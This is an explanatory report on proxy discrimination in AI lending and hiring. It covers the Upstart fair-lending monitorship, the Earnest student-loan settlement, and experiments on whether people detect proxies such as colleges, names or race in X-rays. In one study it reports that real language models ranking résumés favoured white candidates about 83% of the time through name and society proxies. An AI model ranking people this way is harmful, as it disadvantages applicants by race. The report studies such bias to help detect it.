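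Upstart's internal figures for early 2021 showed the same kind of gap for Black applicants when judged by the monitor's limits. Two years earlier, the CFPB had reported that the company's tests showed no disparities needing further analysis under its compliance plan. In response to the monitor's finding, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

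The monitor measured the effect of Upstart's whole model, and the great majority of the model's variables were ordinary credit data, so the gap doesn't show that school data harmed Black applicants. The monitor also noted that such gaps are common in other lenders' models.

It then searched for a less discriminatory alternative by trying many combinations of variables and settings. Two candidates stood out, and the table compares them with Upstart's existing model, using the company's confidential measure of prediction error.

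| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, and within the monitor's limit |
| Applicants who accept a loan | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same approach for future models. The two sides could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model might lose.

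Any model's measured error varies with the loans used to test it. The monitor estimated that the existing model's average error had a 68% chance of falling within ten points of the reported figure. It argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within the same range should be good enough. Upstart wanted to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference. If an alternative were five points worse on every set of loans, the monitor would call the two models comparable, while Upstart would see a consistent loss of accuracy.

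Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor had some evidence that it might not matter. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default. In a separate experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to build it, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. That experiment was imperfect because the analysts had used the later loans to help choose which variables to remove.

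Upstart depends on investors who can take their money elsewhere, and a 3.6% fall in profit could matter to them. That estimate assumed the existing model's predictions were correct, which the monitor doubted. Upstart also generally required an improvement of at least one point to update a model for accuracy alone, so it evidently cared about differences smaller than 4.8 points.

The disagreement was unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warns that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its testing. This seems right, since developers optimize the original model for the same measure used in the comparison. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify that.

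Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved its disparate impact testing before each model update, accepted the 90% limit and introduced a proxy test based on the monitor's. In its final report, the monitor called reading through variables "important but insufficient" and said that lenders must also test them statistically.

### Earnest and the default rate of a borrower's college

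Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate until September 2017. Earnest had launched the product in 2015, eight years after Cuomo compared use of the rate to redlining and a year after the order against Sallie Mae. A reviewer who knew the variable's history could have objected on seeing its name.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, both in approvals and in loan terms. It published no figures on the size of the effect. It also didn't explain why Earnest had dropped the variable in 2017, so it isn't clear whether anyone at the company had noticed the problem.

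The state's account suggests that Earnest's reviewers had little chance to catch proxy discrimination. Earnest's policy called for its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules. According to the state, the officer never received any such certification. The state also alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact, test the effect of certain variables in them, or review its staff's manual loan decisions.

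Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override its model on both approvals and prices. An applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a discount the model hadn't recommended. The state alleged that Earnest later designed another model, for new student loans, partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained this way can learn its designers' assumptions about which careers and degrees are promising, even if nobody includes them as variables.

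Understanding the second rule at issue required no statistics. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who had neither US citizenship nor a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, before considering whether they could repay. The state alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Immigration status is different from national origin, but almost everyone the rule excluded would have been born abroad.

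Rejected applicants would have struggled to discover that their college had counted against them. US lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff chose these reasons from a drop-down menu. The state alleged that some versions of the menu omitted education variables the models used, and that staff picked another reason when the true one was missing. The Attorney General's investigators uncovered these practices using evidence that included company policies and internal messages.

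Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation of the law. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to take on these duties, among others:

- test its lending models and automatic refusal rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update
- keep an inventory of its models, with their training data and test results
- set up a team to oversee its algorithms, and let staff report concerns about bias to it without repercussions
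- give applicants accurate and specific reasons for refusals
- report to the Attorney General on its compliance, with annual updates for three years after the first report

The state relied on its own consumer protection law as well as the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the case depends less on the federal disparate impact rules that the CFPB abandoned a year later.

The settlement also bars Earnest from using the default rate or a college's rank in any future model, and from automatically refusing people without green cards. Earnest may still use the type of degree an applicant held, as its models did before, if the variable passes the company's annual tests.

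## The women's college experiment

Upstart's monitor and the Massachusetts investigators examined how lenders used school data, but didn't measure how readily a person notices that a school is standing in for something else. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They gave some people a lending AI that used applicants' gender and others one that used applicants' colleges, some of which were women's colleges. Both AIs were equally biased against women, so the researchers could compare how well people noticed a protected attribute with how well they noticed its proxy.

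### The same bias by two routes

The loans came from Prosper, an online platform for small loans. The researchers used about 14,000 that borrowers had either repaid or fallen behind on. Because the records didn't include gender, the researchers invented one for each borrower so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time.

They then invented a college for each borrower, based on the invented gender. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, and most were mixed. College therefore predicted repayment only because it predicted gender, which makes it a pure proxy, like area N. Nothing else in the profiles revealed much about gender. Attending a given women's college had a correlation of at least 0.27 with gender, while the strongest correlation among the other numerical variables was 0.014.

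The participants were 350 US crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. Each viewed the profiles of ten loan applicants, one at a time. Each profile listed the loan's size and purpose, the applicant's job, employment status and state, and either gender or college, but never both. It also gave the AI's prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time. Participants then made their own prediction on a five-point scale.

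Every set of ten contained five women and five men, though people with the college version couldn't see which were which. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay. A lender that approved everyone predicted to repay would accept women at two-thirds the rate of men.

About 60% of participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how much each variable had influenced the AI's prediction. Blue bars pointed towards on-time repayment and red bars towards late payment.

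After judging the first ten applicants, participants rated how much they agreed that the AI was fair across genders. The researchers then told everyone that the AI had failed the four-fifths rule, because its acceptance rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men. Half of those with the college version also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other half were told only that an AI can discriminate through proxies, for example by using ZIP code in place of race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants and answered the survey again.

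### Noticing the bias and acting on it

The table shows how each form of help changed two measures. One is the fairness rating, from 1 to 5. The AI was biased, so a lower rating means people recognised the bias better. The other is women's acceptance rate divided by men's, which was 0.67 for the AI alone and would be 1 if the rates were equal. For example, if people accepted 60% of men and 54% of women, the ratio would be 0.90, and a fall of 0.10 would mean accepting only 48% of women. "None" means no statistically reliable change.

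| What changed | Gender version: fairness rating | Gender version: women-to-men ratio | College version: fairness rating | College version: women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, before any disclosure | −0.89 | −0.13 | None | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | None | None | None | None |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanations | – | – | −0.42 | None |
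| Bias disclosed, with explanations | None | None | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanations | – | – | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Explanations and full disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01 | None | −0.46 | None |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when it came through gender, lowering the fairness rating by almost a full point. A bar labelled "Gender" needs no interpretation. Explanations didn't lower the rating when the bias came through college.

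In both versions, however, explanations made people's decisions less equal. Seeing them lowered participants' acceptance rate for women by 13 percentage points in the gender version and 7 in the college version, but hardly changed the rate for men. So even people who recognised the bias didn't reliably correct for it. Many wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, but one agreed with a prediction because "according to AI, male gender is more likely to complete loan".

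Participants' comments suggest that, in the college version, people who saw no explanations relied on their own impressions of colleges. One had "never heard of Kenyon College". People who saw explanations tended to adopt the AI's view. They wrote that graduates of women's colleges hadn't gone to a good college and that graduates of mixed colleges had, although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. Explanations also raised ratings of the college-based AI's predictability by 0.69 points on a five-point scale. People seem to have noticed the pattern and taken it as information about the quality of the colleges.

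Explanations also made participants slightly more accurate, by about four points in the gender version and two in the college version. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, and people who rejected women therefore tended to be right. At a lender with similar records, someone who accepted the proxy without question would also look like the better judge.

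### Knowing that Bryn Mawr is a women's college

One participant with the college version had learned that the AI was biased against women but hadn't seen which colleges were associated with women. They were worried about gender and race but didn't know how to detect either from the charts. The participant wrote that an applicant from Bryn Mawr "gave me pause because I \*think\* Bryn Mawr College is an all-women's college".

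The college is a women's college, so this person had nearly found the proxy. The explanation could show that the applicant's college counted against them, but not that its students were women. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* makes the same point formally. In its example, none of the explanations for a decision about an applicant named Yahya mentions sex, so the decision appears unbiased. One needs background knowledge to see that those explanations apply only to men.

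Participants recognized unfairness better when Goyal and colleagues told them about the link between college and gender. Among people without explanations, disclosing the bias alone made no reliable difference to the fairness rating, but disclosing the link as well lowered it by 0.42. Among people with explanations, the rating fell in both cases, but it fell further when the link was disclosed. The share who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI rose by 22 percentage points among those told about the link and hardly changed among the others.

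People who generally trusted AI were also worse at recognising bias when the AI used college as a proxy for gender. They rated that AI as fairer than other participants did, but general trust made no such difference when the AI used gender openly.

Knowing about the link didn't always change decisions. Some participants couldn't remember which colleges were mixed. Many acknowledged the bias but still agreed with the AI or chose "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement. One participant who was told that the AI was biased said that if it was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

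Among people who saw explanations, disclosing the bias and the link made decisions more equal. They accepted 10 percentage points more women, and accuracy fell by only one or two points. But the explanations had made decisions less equal, lowering the ratio by 0.10, and the disclosures, which raised it by 0.16, mostly offset this effect. The ratio was only 0.03 higher for people given both explanations and disclosures than for people given neither, a difference that could easily be chance.

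An organisation that already shows its staff explanations would therefore benefit from also telling them what it knows about bias and proxies. For an organisation that provides neither, adding both should help staff recognise bias, but this experiment gives little reason to expect more equal decisions.

The improvement after disclosure may also be partly due to the survey. Everyone had just answered a question about fairness between genders, and no group judged a second set of ten applicants without some kind of disclosure. The researchers therefore can't separate the effect of the disclosures from that of the question or of practice.

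### When the highlighted words look relevant

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations made of highlighted words. They asked 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and got six wrong, mistaking three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

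All participants saw the same recommendations, but the explanations differed. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw highlighted words from a model that could use only job-related words, such as "faculty", "phd" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlighted words from a model that could use only words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers had chosen biographies on which the two models agreed.

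| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fairness rating, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Recommendations that people overrode | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Women professors mistaken for teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Men professors mistaken for teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |

People rated the AI one point fairer when the highlighted words were about the job, even though it gave the same recommendations and made the same stereotyped mistakes. They also overrode it less often than people who saw gendered words. The gap between women and men professors in the last two rows was about 19 points without highlighting, 24 with job-related words highlighted, and 10 with gendered words highlighted.

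About half of the improvement in that last figure came from people making more mistakes about men, so it is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. Highlighting gendered words made participants override the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues found that neither kind of highlighting helped people tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones.

Someone reviewing AI-proposed variables is usually in the same position as the people who saw job-related words, because the reasons given for the variables sound relevant and rarely mention gender. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have suspected "dance" or "engineering" alone, because they saw those words alongside pronouns and words like "husband".

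### Decisions after the AI has gone

An earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin, *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), also found that explanations could make decisions less fair. The researchers analysed data from 459 crowd workers who acted as travel agents and bid for Airbnb listings in New York. An AI predicted the lowest price each host would accept. One version of the AI gave heavy weight to whether the host was Black or white, and another gave it very little. Some participants also saw colours showing how each variable had affected the prediction.

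Participants bid on two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. The typical participant bid the same for both without explanations, but with explanations, the typical bid for the Black host was lower by 3.6% of the client's budget, or about $7 on a budget of $200. Participants could see the host's race, so this didn't test whether they could spot proxies. But the result supports the finding from the gender version that seeing how an AI uses a protected attribute can lead people to use it too.

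Participants then bid on ten more listings without the AI. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences in fairness between the groups, although Goyal and colleagues cite the study as finding that explanations made these later decisions less fair too. Participants had used the AI for only ten listings and hadn't learned whether their bids had succeeded. A reviewer who reads explanations every day for years might absorb more of a model's biases.

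### Judging applicants and judging variables

Reviewing variables is easier in some ways than the task in the women's college experiment. Participants judged applicants one at a time, and to find the proxy they had to notice a pattern across ten profiles. A reviewer who sees "university" on a list can immediately ask which groups it might stand for. Participants also spent the first half of the experiment predicting repayment, with no instruction to look for bias, whereas a bank's fair lending team exists to look for it.

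The participants who most resembled a professional reviewer were those who saw explanations and had learned that the AI was biased, but not about the link with colleges. A bank reviewer is in a similar position after a model fails a disparate impact test, knowing that there is a gap but not which variables cause it. These participants rated the AI as less fair and accepted more women, but they were no more likely to name unfairness as their reason for disagreeing with it.

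A professional would also have better information. The researchers' chart of colleges and gender is similar to a bank's correlation check, and a bank with data on applicants' sex should easily catch a women's college acting as a proxy for sex. Without that data, a reviewer could still look up Bryn Mawr or ask a language model about it.

Proxies are harder to catch when reviewers can't look them up. The credit experience ratio gives low scores to recent immigrants, but no directory lists it, and lenders usually have no data on national origin. A reviewer would have even less information than the participant who half-remembered Bryn Mawr. The experiment also used a simple proxy, so it can't show how people handle complex ones.

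The experiment also didn't measure false alarms. Every participant worked with a biased AI, so someone who considered all AI unfair would have seemed to detect the bias. At the end of the college version, the survey asked which of six variables might have led to gender bias. Ticking "University" would be a hit and ticking any other variable a false alarm, so the answers could have been used to calculate both rates, but Goyal and colleagues don't report these results.

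Other researchers have asked people to judge variables directly, but had no right answers to check the judgments against. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed people about variables for predicting crime and found considerable disagreement over which were unfair to use. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reports that people cared most about whether a variable was relevant, was reliable and caused the outcome, and less about whether it resulted from membership of a protected group. People who judge this way would probably approve a proxy that came with a sensible reason.

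### Later studies, and studies with experts

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between gender and college, with lay people or with professionals. The closest later work is *Raising User Awareness of Bias-Leakage via Proxies in AI Models* (Daish, Roach and Dix, 2023), which proposed showing decision-makers how bias enters a model through proxies. Its explanations would show how much each variable contributed to unfairness between groups, whereas most explanations show how much each contributed to a prediction. In the women's college experiment, a chart of these contributions would have put a long bar beside "University" and labelled it as bias, so participants wouldn't have needed to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college.

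Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart of this kind. They asked 48 lay people to decide whether to grant parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and the chart, in an order that varied between people. They measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the person judged more accurately. The difference averaged 27 percentage points when people worked alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart added.

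The number of decisions also changed, which weakens this apparently strong evidence for the chart. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces bigger differences in smaller samples. Participants were right about 60% of the time throughout. Someone with that accuracy and no bias would show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers didn't matter, but chance could still account for the whole improvement.

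The study also contained no real proxy. The researchers removed the links between race and criminal history from the candidates' records and generated the charts at random. When they checked whether participants understood the charts, about 60% of answers correctly identified which group, if any, the AI was biased against. An organisation could produce real charts like these only if it had data on the protected attribute.

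The little evidence available on whether experts do better than crowd workers isn't encouraging. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found that specialists in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a biased bail model when its explanation left out race and gender. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence 290 people required before making a judgement, and that experts were just as susceptible as novices. That experiment wasn't about proxies, and neither study tested bank reviewers, who have more time and can ask for data.

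## Human oversight of biased advice in hiring and lending

Most participants in those experiments were lay people, who may be easier to mislead than people who hire or lend for a living. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, in an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, partly to prevent discrimination, and the researchers wanted to know whether such oversight works.

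### An AI that came with a warning

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the hiring task, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending task, the researchers offered each applicant a loan of 100 points (€4.30) that would triple in value, and asked how much the applicant would pay back. The professionals then tried to pick applicants who had added quickly or promised to repay generously, and earned more if they chose well.

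Two kinds of AI, trained on the applicants' results, gave advice. Both used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on questions about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI left those two variables out. The researchers had tried a more sophisticated correction, but it couldn't protect both attributes at once. Experts who later discussed the study questioned whether leaving out gender and nationality was enough, since the remaining variables could still act as proxies for them.

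Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its overall grade and its grade for each characteristic, which ranged from two minus signs to two plus signs.

Unlike those in the women's college experiment, these participants had little to detect. The researchers told everyone with the generic AI that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. A table showed that it gave gender high importance and favored men. On the profiles, a plus sign might appear beside "Male" and a minus sign beside "Female". The researchers told the other group that relying on the fair AI would keep them from discriminating.

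The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but not very often. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) add in the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, that participants afterwards rated the two AIs as equally fair.

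Human-resources staff also chose poorly. Working alone, they picked applicants who averaged 59 correct sums, no better than a random choice. With either AI, the average was 60. They could have reached 65 by always following the generic AI, or 61 by always following the fair one. These last two figures are probably too high, because the researchers had trained the AIs on the same applicants.

Experience may not have helped much here, since few recruiters know what sort of person adds quickly. Experience and an explicit warning together weren't enough protection against the generic AI. Because the study had no lay comparison group, it can't show whether professionals resisted that AI better than others would have.

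### Gender and nationality

Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women. The regression in the full report implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, became a preference for men with the generic AI. The detailed results in the full report are milder, showing less discrimination against men with either AI and a switch to favouring men mainly among male professionals.

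The generic AI's bias toward men partly cancelled the professionals' bias toward women, so a monitor who looked only at the totals for women and men might have thought the AI was an improvement.

The results for nationality were different. When working alone, German professionals favoured German applicants, while Italian professionals favoured neither nationality. The fair AI didn't change the German professionals' preference. With the generic AI, participants chose Italian applicants less often. Gaudeul and colleagues write in one place that this change was larger among Italian professionals, but in another that the AI influenced Germans more.

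It isn't clear why an AI that ignored both attributes would remove one preference and leave the other. The preference for women was small to begin with, so chance may partly explain the difference.

Before making choices, participants said what kind of applicant they preferred. Those who preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and this tendency was about as strong with either AI as without one.

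That result bears on the worry that accurate advice from a fair AI could help a prejudiced manager discriminate. Suppose a manager would accept a worker up to two points worse to hire a man. If a woman would score 7 and a man 6, an accurate AI shows the manager that the man is only one point worse, so the manager hires him. Without the AI, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment showed no sign of this effect, but participants followed the AI so rarely that the effect may have had little chance to appear.

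### Why they went along with it

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group workshops. The volunteers generally saw their job as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines for the sake of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy.

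One Italian bank employee, comparing two applicants aloud, assumed that the German applicant probably had better pay because wages were higher in Germany. The employee was using nationality, a protected attribute, as a proxy for income. A reviewer who reasons this way may see nothing wrong with a variable that tracks nationality.

Most of the volunteers didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Bank staff in particular said they would trust an AI more after comparing its advice with what borrowers later did. Such comparisons would help them spot an inaccurate AI, but could also increase their trust in a proxy that predicts default well.

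These explanations come from a few people who chose to be interviewed, and people were poor judges of their own behaviour in this experiment. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its advice.

### Names and student societies

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave people biased advice without warning them. They told participants the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's and saved time. They analysed 1,526 hiring choices by 528 people in the United States, for 16 jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

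For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés, all from men, and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him. Every remaining selection had either two white candidates and one of the others, or one white candidate and two of the others.

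The résumés did not state a candidate's race. Instead, the researchers signalled it with names, such as Todd or Jamal, and with posts in student and community groups. One candidate might be treasurer of a Black student union, and another treasurer of a student union with no race in its title. Few Americans would have needed help to guess a candidate's race from these proxies, whereas participants in the women's college experiment had to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college.

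The researchers simulated the AI's advice at several levels of bias. For the moderate level, they had three real language models rank résumés by how well they matched each job, then copied the models' average preferences. When Black and white candidates competed, about 83% of the top-ranked résumés belonged to white candidates. The models could infer race only from the names and groups, so this was a proxy effect. At the severe level, the AI recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. Some participants saw the same biases in reverse.

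Everyone first made a choice without AI, then made three more, one each with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often they chose more white candidates than others.

| The AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured white candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
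| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favoured the other candidates about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only the other candidates | 9% | 14% |

People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and followed the severe bias only slightly less closely. The effect was far stronger than in the European study, but the tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to professional experience. Wilson and colleagues had made the four qualified candidates about equally good, so people could use the AI's advice to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. The European participants chose between applicants who differed in several ways, and they knew how the AI worked.

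### Bias training and personal traits

About half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. This test measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures when, for example, they must press the same key for white people and high status. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

Taking the test first made choices less stereotyped. It raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13 percentage points and lowered the preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs by a similar amount. The overall pattern was statistically reliable, but none of the comparisons between particular groups was.

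Wilson and colleagues suggest that such training could make people more resilient to biased AI, but they report no reliable sign that the test's effect depended on what the AI had recommended. The test may therefore have shifted people's choices in general without helping them recognise biased advice.

Participants' test scores didn't help predict their choices, and neither did their stated beliefs about race and status, their hiring experience, or their knowledge of how employers use AI. However, few participants were likely to be expert recruiters, and when asked about their hiring experience, they most often said they had a little.

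Participants' opinions of the advice did matter, but the effect depended on the direction of the bias. Among those who called the advice unimportant, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes moved choices by only about 4 points on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes moved them by 49. Perhaps these people recognised a familiar stereotype and discounted it, but didn't think to question an AI that recommended only Black candidates for a well-paid job. This was an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

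### Missing a bias, deferring to it or sharing it

Someone who accepts biased advice may not have noticed the bias, may have noticed it but deferred to the AI, or may share the bias and think the AI is right. Better information would help someone who hasn't noticed the bias but do little for someone who shares it.

Shared bias is unlikely to explain why people in the hiring experiment followed the AI's advice. Without AI, they chose white and other candidates at similar rates, and with AI they followed the advice whichever group it favoured. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants had noticed a racial pattern, so they can't distinguish people who missed it from people who noticed it and deferred to the AI anyway. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people judged job candidates with German or Turkish backgrounds. Participants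 relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias, which suggests that failing to notice is at least part of the problem.

The warning in the European study should have ensured that participants noticed the bias, but the equal fairness ratings leave some doubt. Participants may not have taken the warning in, or they may have thought that using gender and nationality was fair. The second explanation fits poorly with their average answer that choosing applicants by gender or nationality was "rarely" acceptable in the experiment.

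This study separates shared bias from deference better because the researchers asked about preferences beforehand and included a group without AI. They found evidence of both, as the generic AI shifted choices toward its own bias while people's existing preferences still influenced those choices as much as before. Stated preferences are an imperfect measure of bias, though. Slightly more than half the professionals said they preferred men, yet those working alone tended to choose women.

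In the women's college experiment, Goyal and colleagues asked people to rate the AI's fairness as well as make decisions, so they could separate noticing unfairness from acting on it. None of the three studies separates all the causes for each individual, which an organisation would need to do before deciding how to train a particular reviewer.

### Recruiters who couldn't see gender

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between 2023 and 2025. For each vacancy, an AI suggests candidates to a recruiter, who can go through the suggestions or skip them before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs.

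The AI's suggestions treated qualified women and men less equally than the lists recruiters made themselves did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who reviewed the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates.

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender, so the recruiters are very unlikely to have noticed a gender imbalance and corrected it. They may have found different people because they searched by different criteria from the AI's. Human involvement can therefore make results fairer even if nobody catches a proxy. But the recruiters chose when to use the AI's suggestions, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked, so the kinds of jobs may explain some of the difference.

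Experience can also be a disadvantage. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI. Dell'Acqua compared this result to falling asleep at the wheel.

### Why one case isn't enough

To detect bias against a group, a person who oversees individual recommendations has to find a pattern across cases. One woman's rejection is not evidence of bias, because even a fair AI rejects some women.

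Several cases may not be enough to reveal bias either. In the women's college experiment, the AI accepted two of the five women and three of the five men in each set. A fair AI that accepted half of each group over time would produce a gap at least that large against women in more than a third of such sets. With 100 women and 100 men, a fair AI would be very unlikely to accept 40% or fewer of the women and 60% or more of the men, so the same gap would be convincing evidence of bias.

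Participants in the hiring experiment had even less evidence for judging whether the AI was biased, because each saw severely biased advice only once. An unbiased AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both white candidates one time in six.

Showing overseers running totals for each group would address this directly, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. The closest is the parole study by Daish and colleagues, who put a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias beside each recommendation. They report that decisions became fairer by sex as well as by ethnicity, although the charts did not cover sex. Perhaps the charts made people more careful generally, but the unequal numbers of decisions could also explain this result.

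Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor both the AI's output and the decisions people make with it, and review cases where people override the AI. Someone with all the records would then look for patterns, instead of the overseer.

If an organisation has data on the protected attribute, its reviewers can check a proposed variable once for all applicants, instead of having to reconstruct a pattern from individual cases.

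A reviewer without the data may be worse off than the overseers in these experiments. The European professionals could see each applicant's gender and nationality, and the American participants could read names and society memberships. A reviewer of the credit experience ratio sees a formula and the reason given for it, but no information about individual applicants.

The reviewer can also defer to the AI or share its bias. The interviews suggest that many professionals would prioritize their company's interest in fewer defaults. A recruiter who accepts one biased recommendation harms the candidates for one job, but a reviewer who approves a proxy affects every applicant the model assesses until someone tests it again.

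## Signals people cannot see: race in X-rays and hidden cues

Participants in the hiring experiments could see the clue, such as a gender on a profile or a name like Jamal. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical scans very accurately, but couldn't work out how the networks do it. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret these scans, have generally assumed that scans give them no information about a patient's race.

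### Predicting race from a scan

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Their main datasets contained about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients at hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. Smaller datasets contained CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

The networks recognised Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A network trained on one dataset still scored about 0.96 or more on another. The AUC was lower for mammograms, at 0.81.

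The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. If the networks were inferring race from body build, for example, body-mass index alone should predict race well.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 at most |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
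| Disease | Use X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| All of these at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray, which include bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of these comes close to explaining the result. But disease may matter more than the table suggests, because a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group scored only 0.75. Balancing the groups probably meant discarding many scans, which could also explain the lower score.

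Next, the researchers degraded the images. The networks' AUC was above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and they did better than chance even at 4 by 4, when an X-ray is just 16 grey squares. Noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. The networks still performed well when a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, although the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that these images were X-rays.

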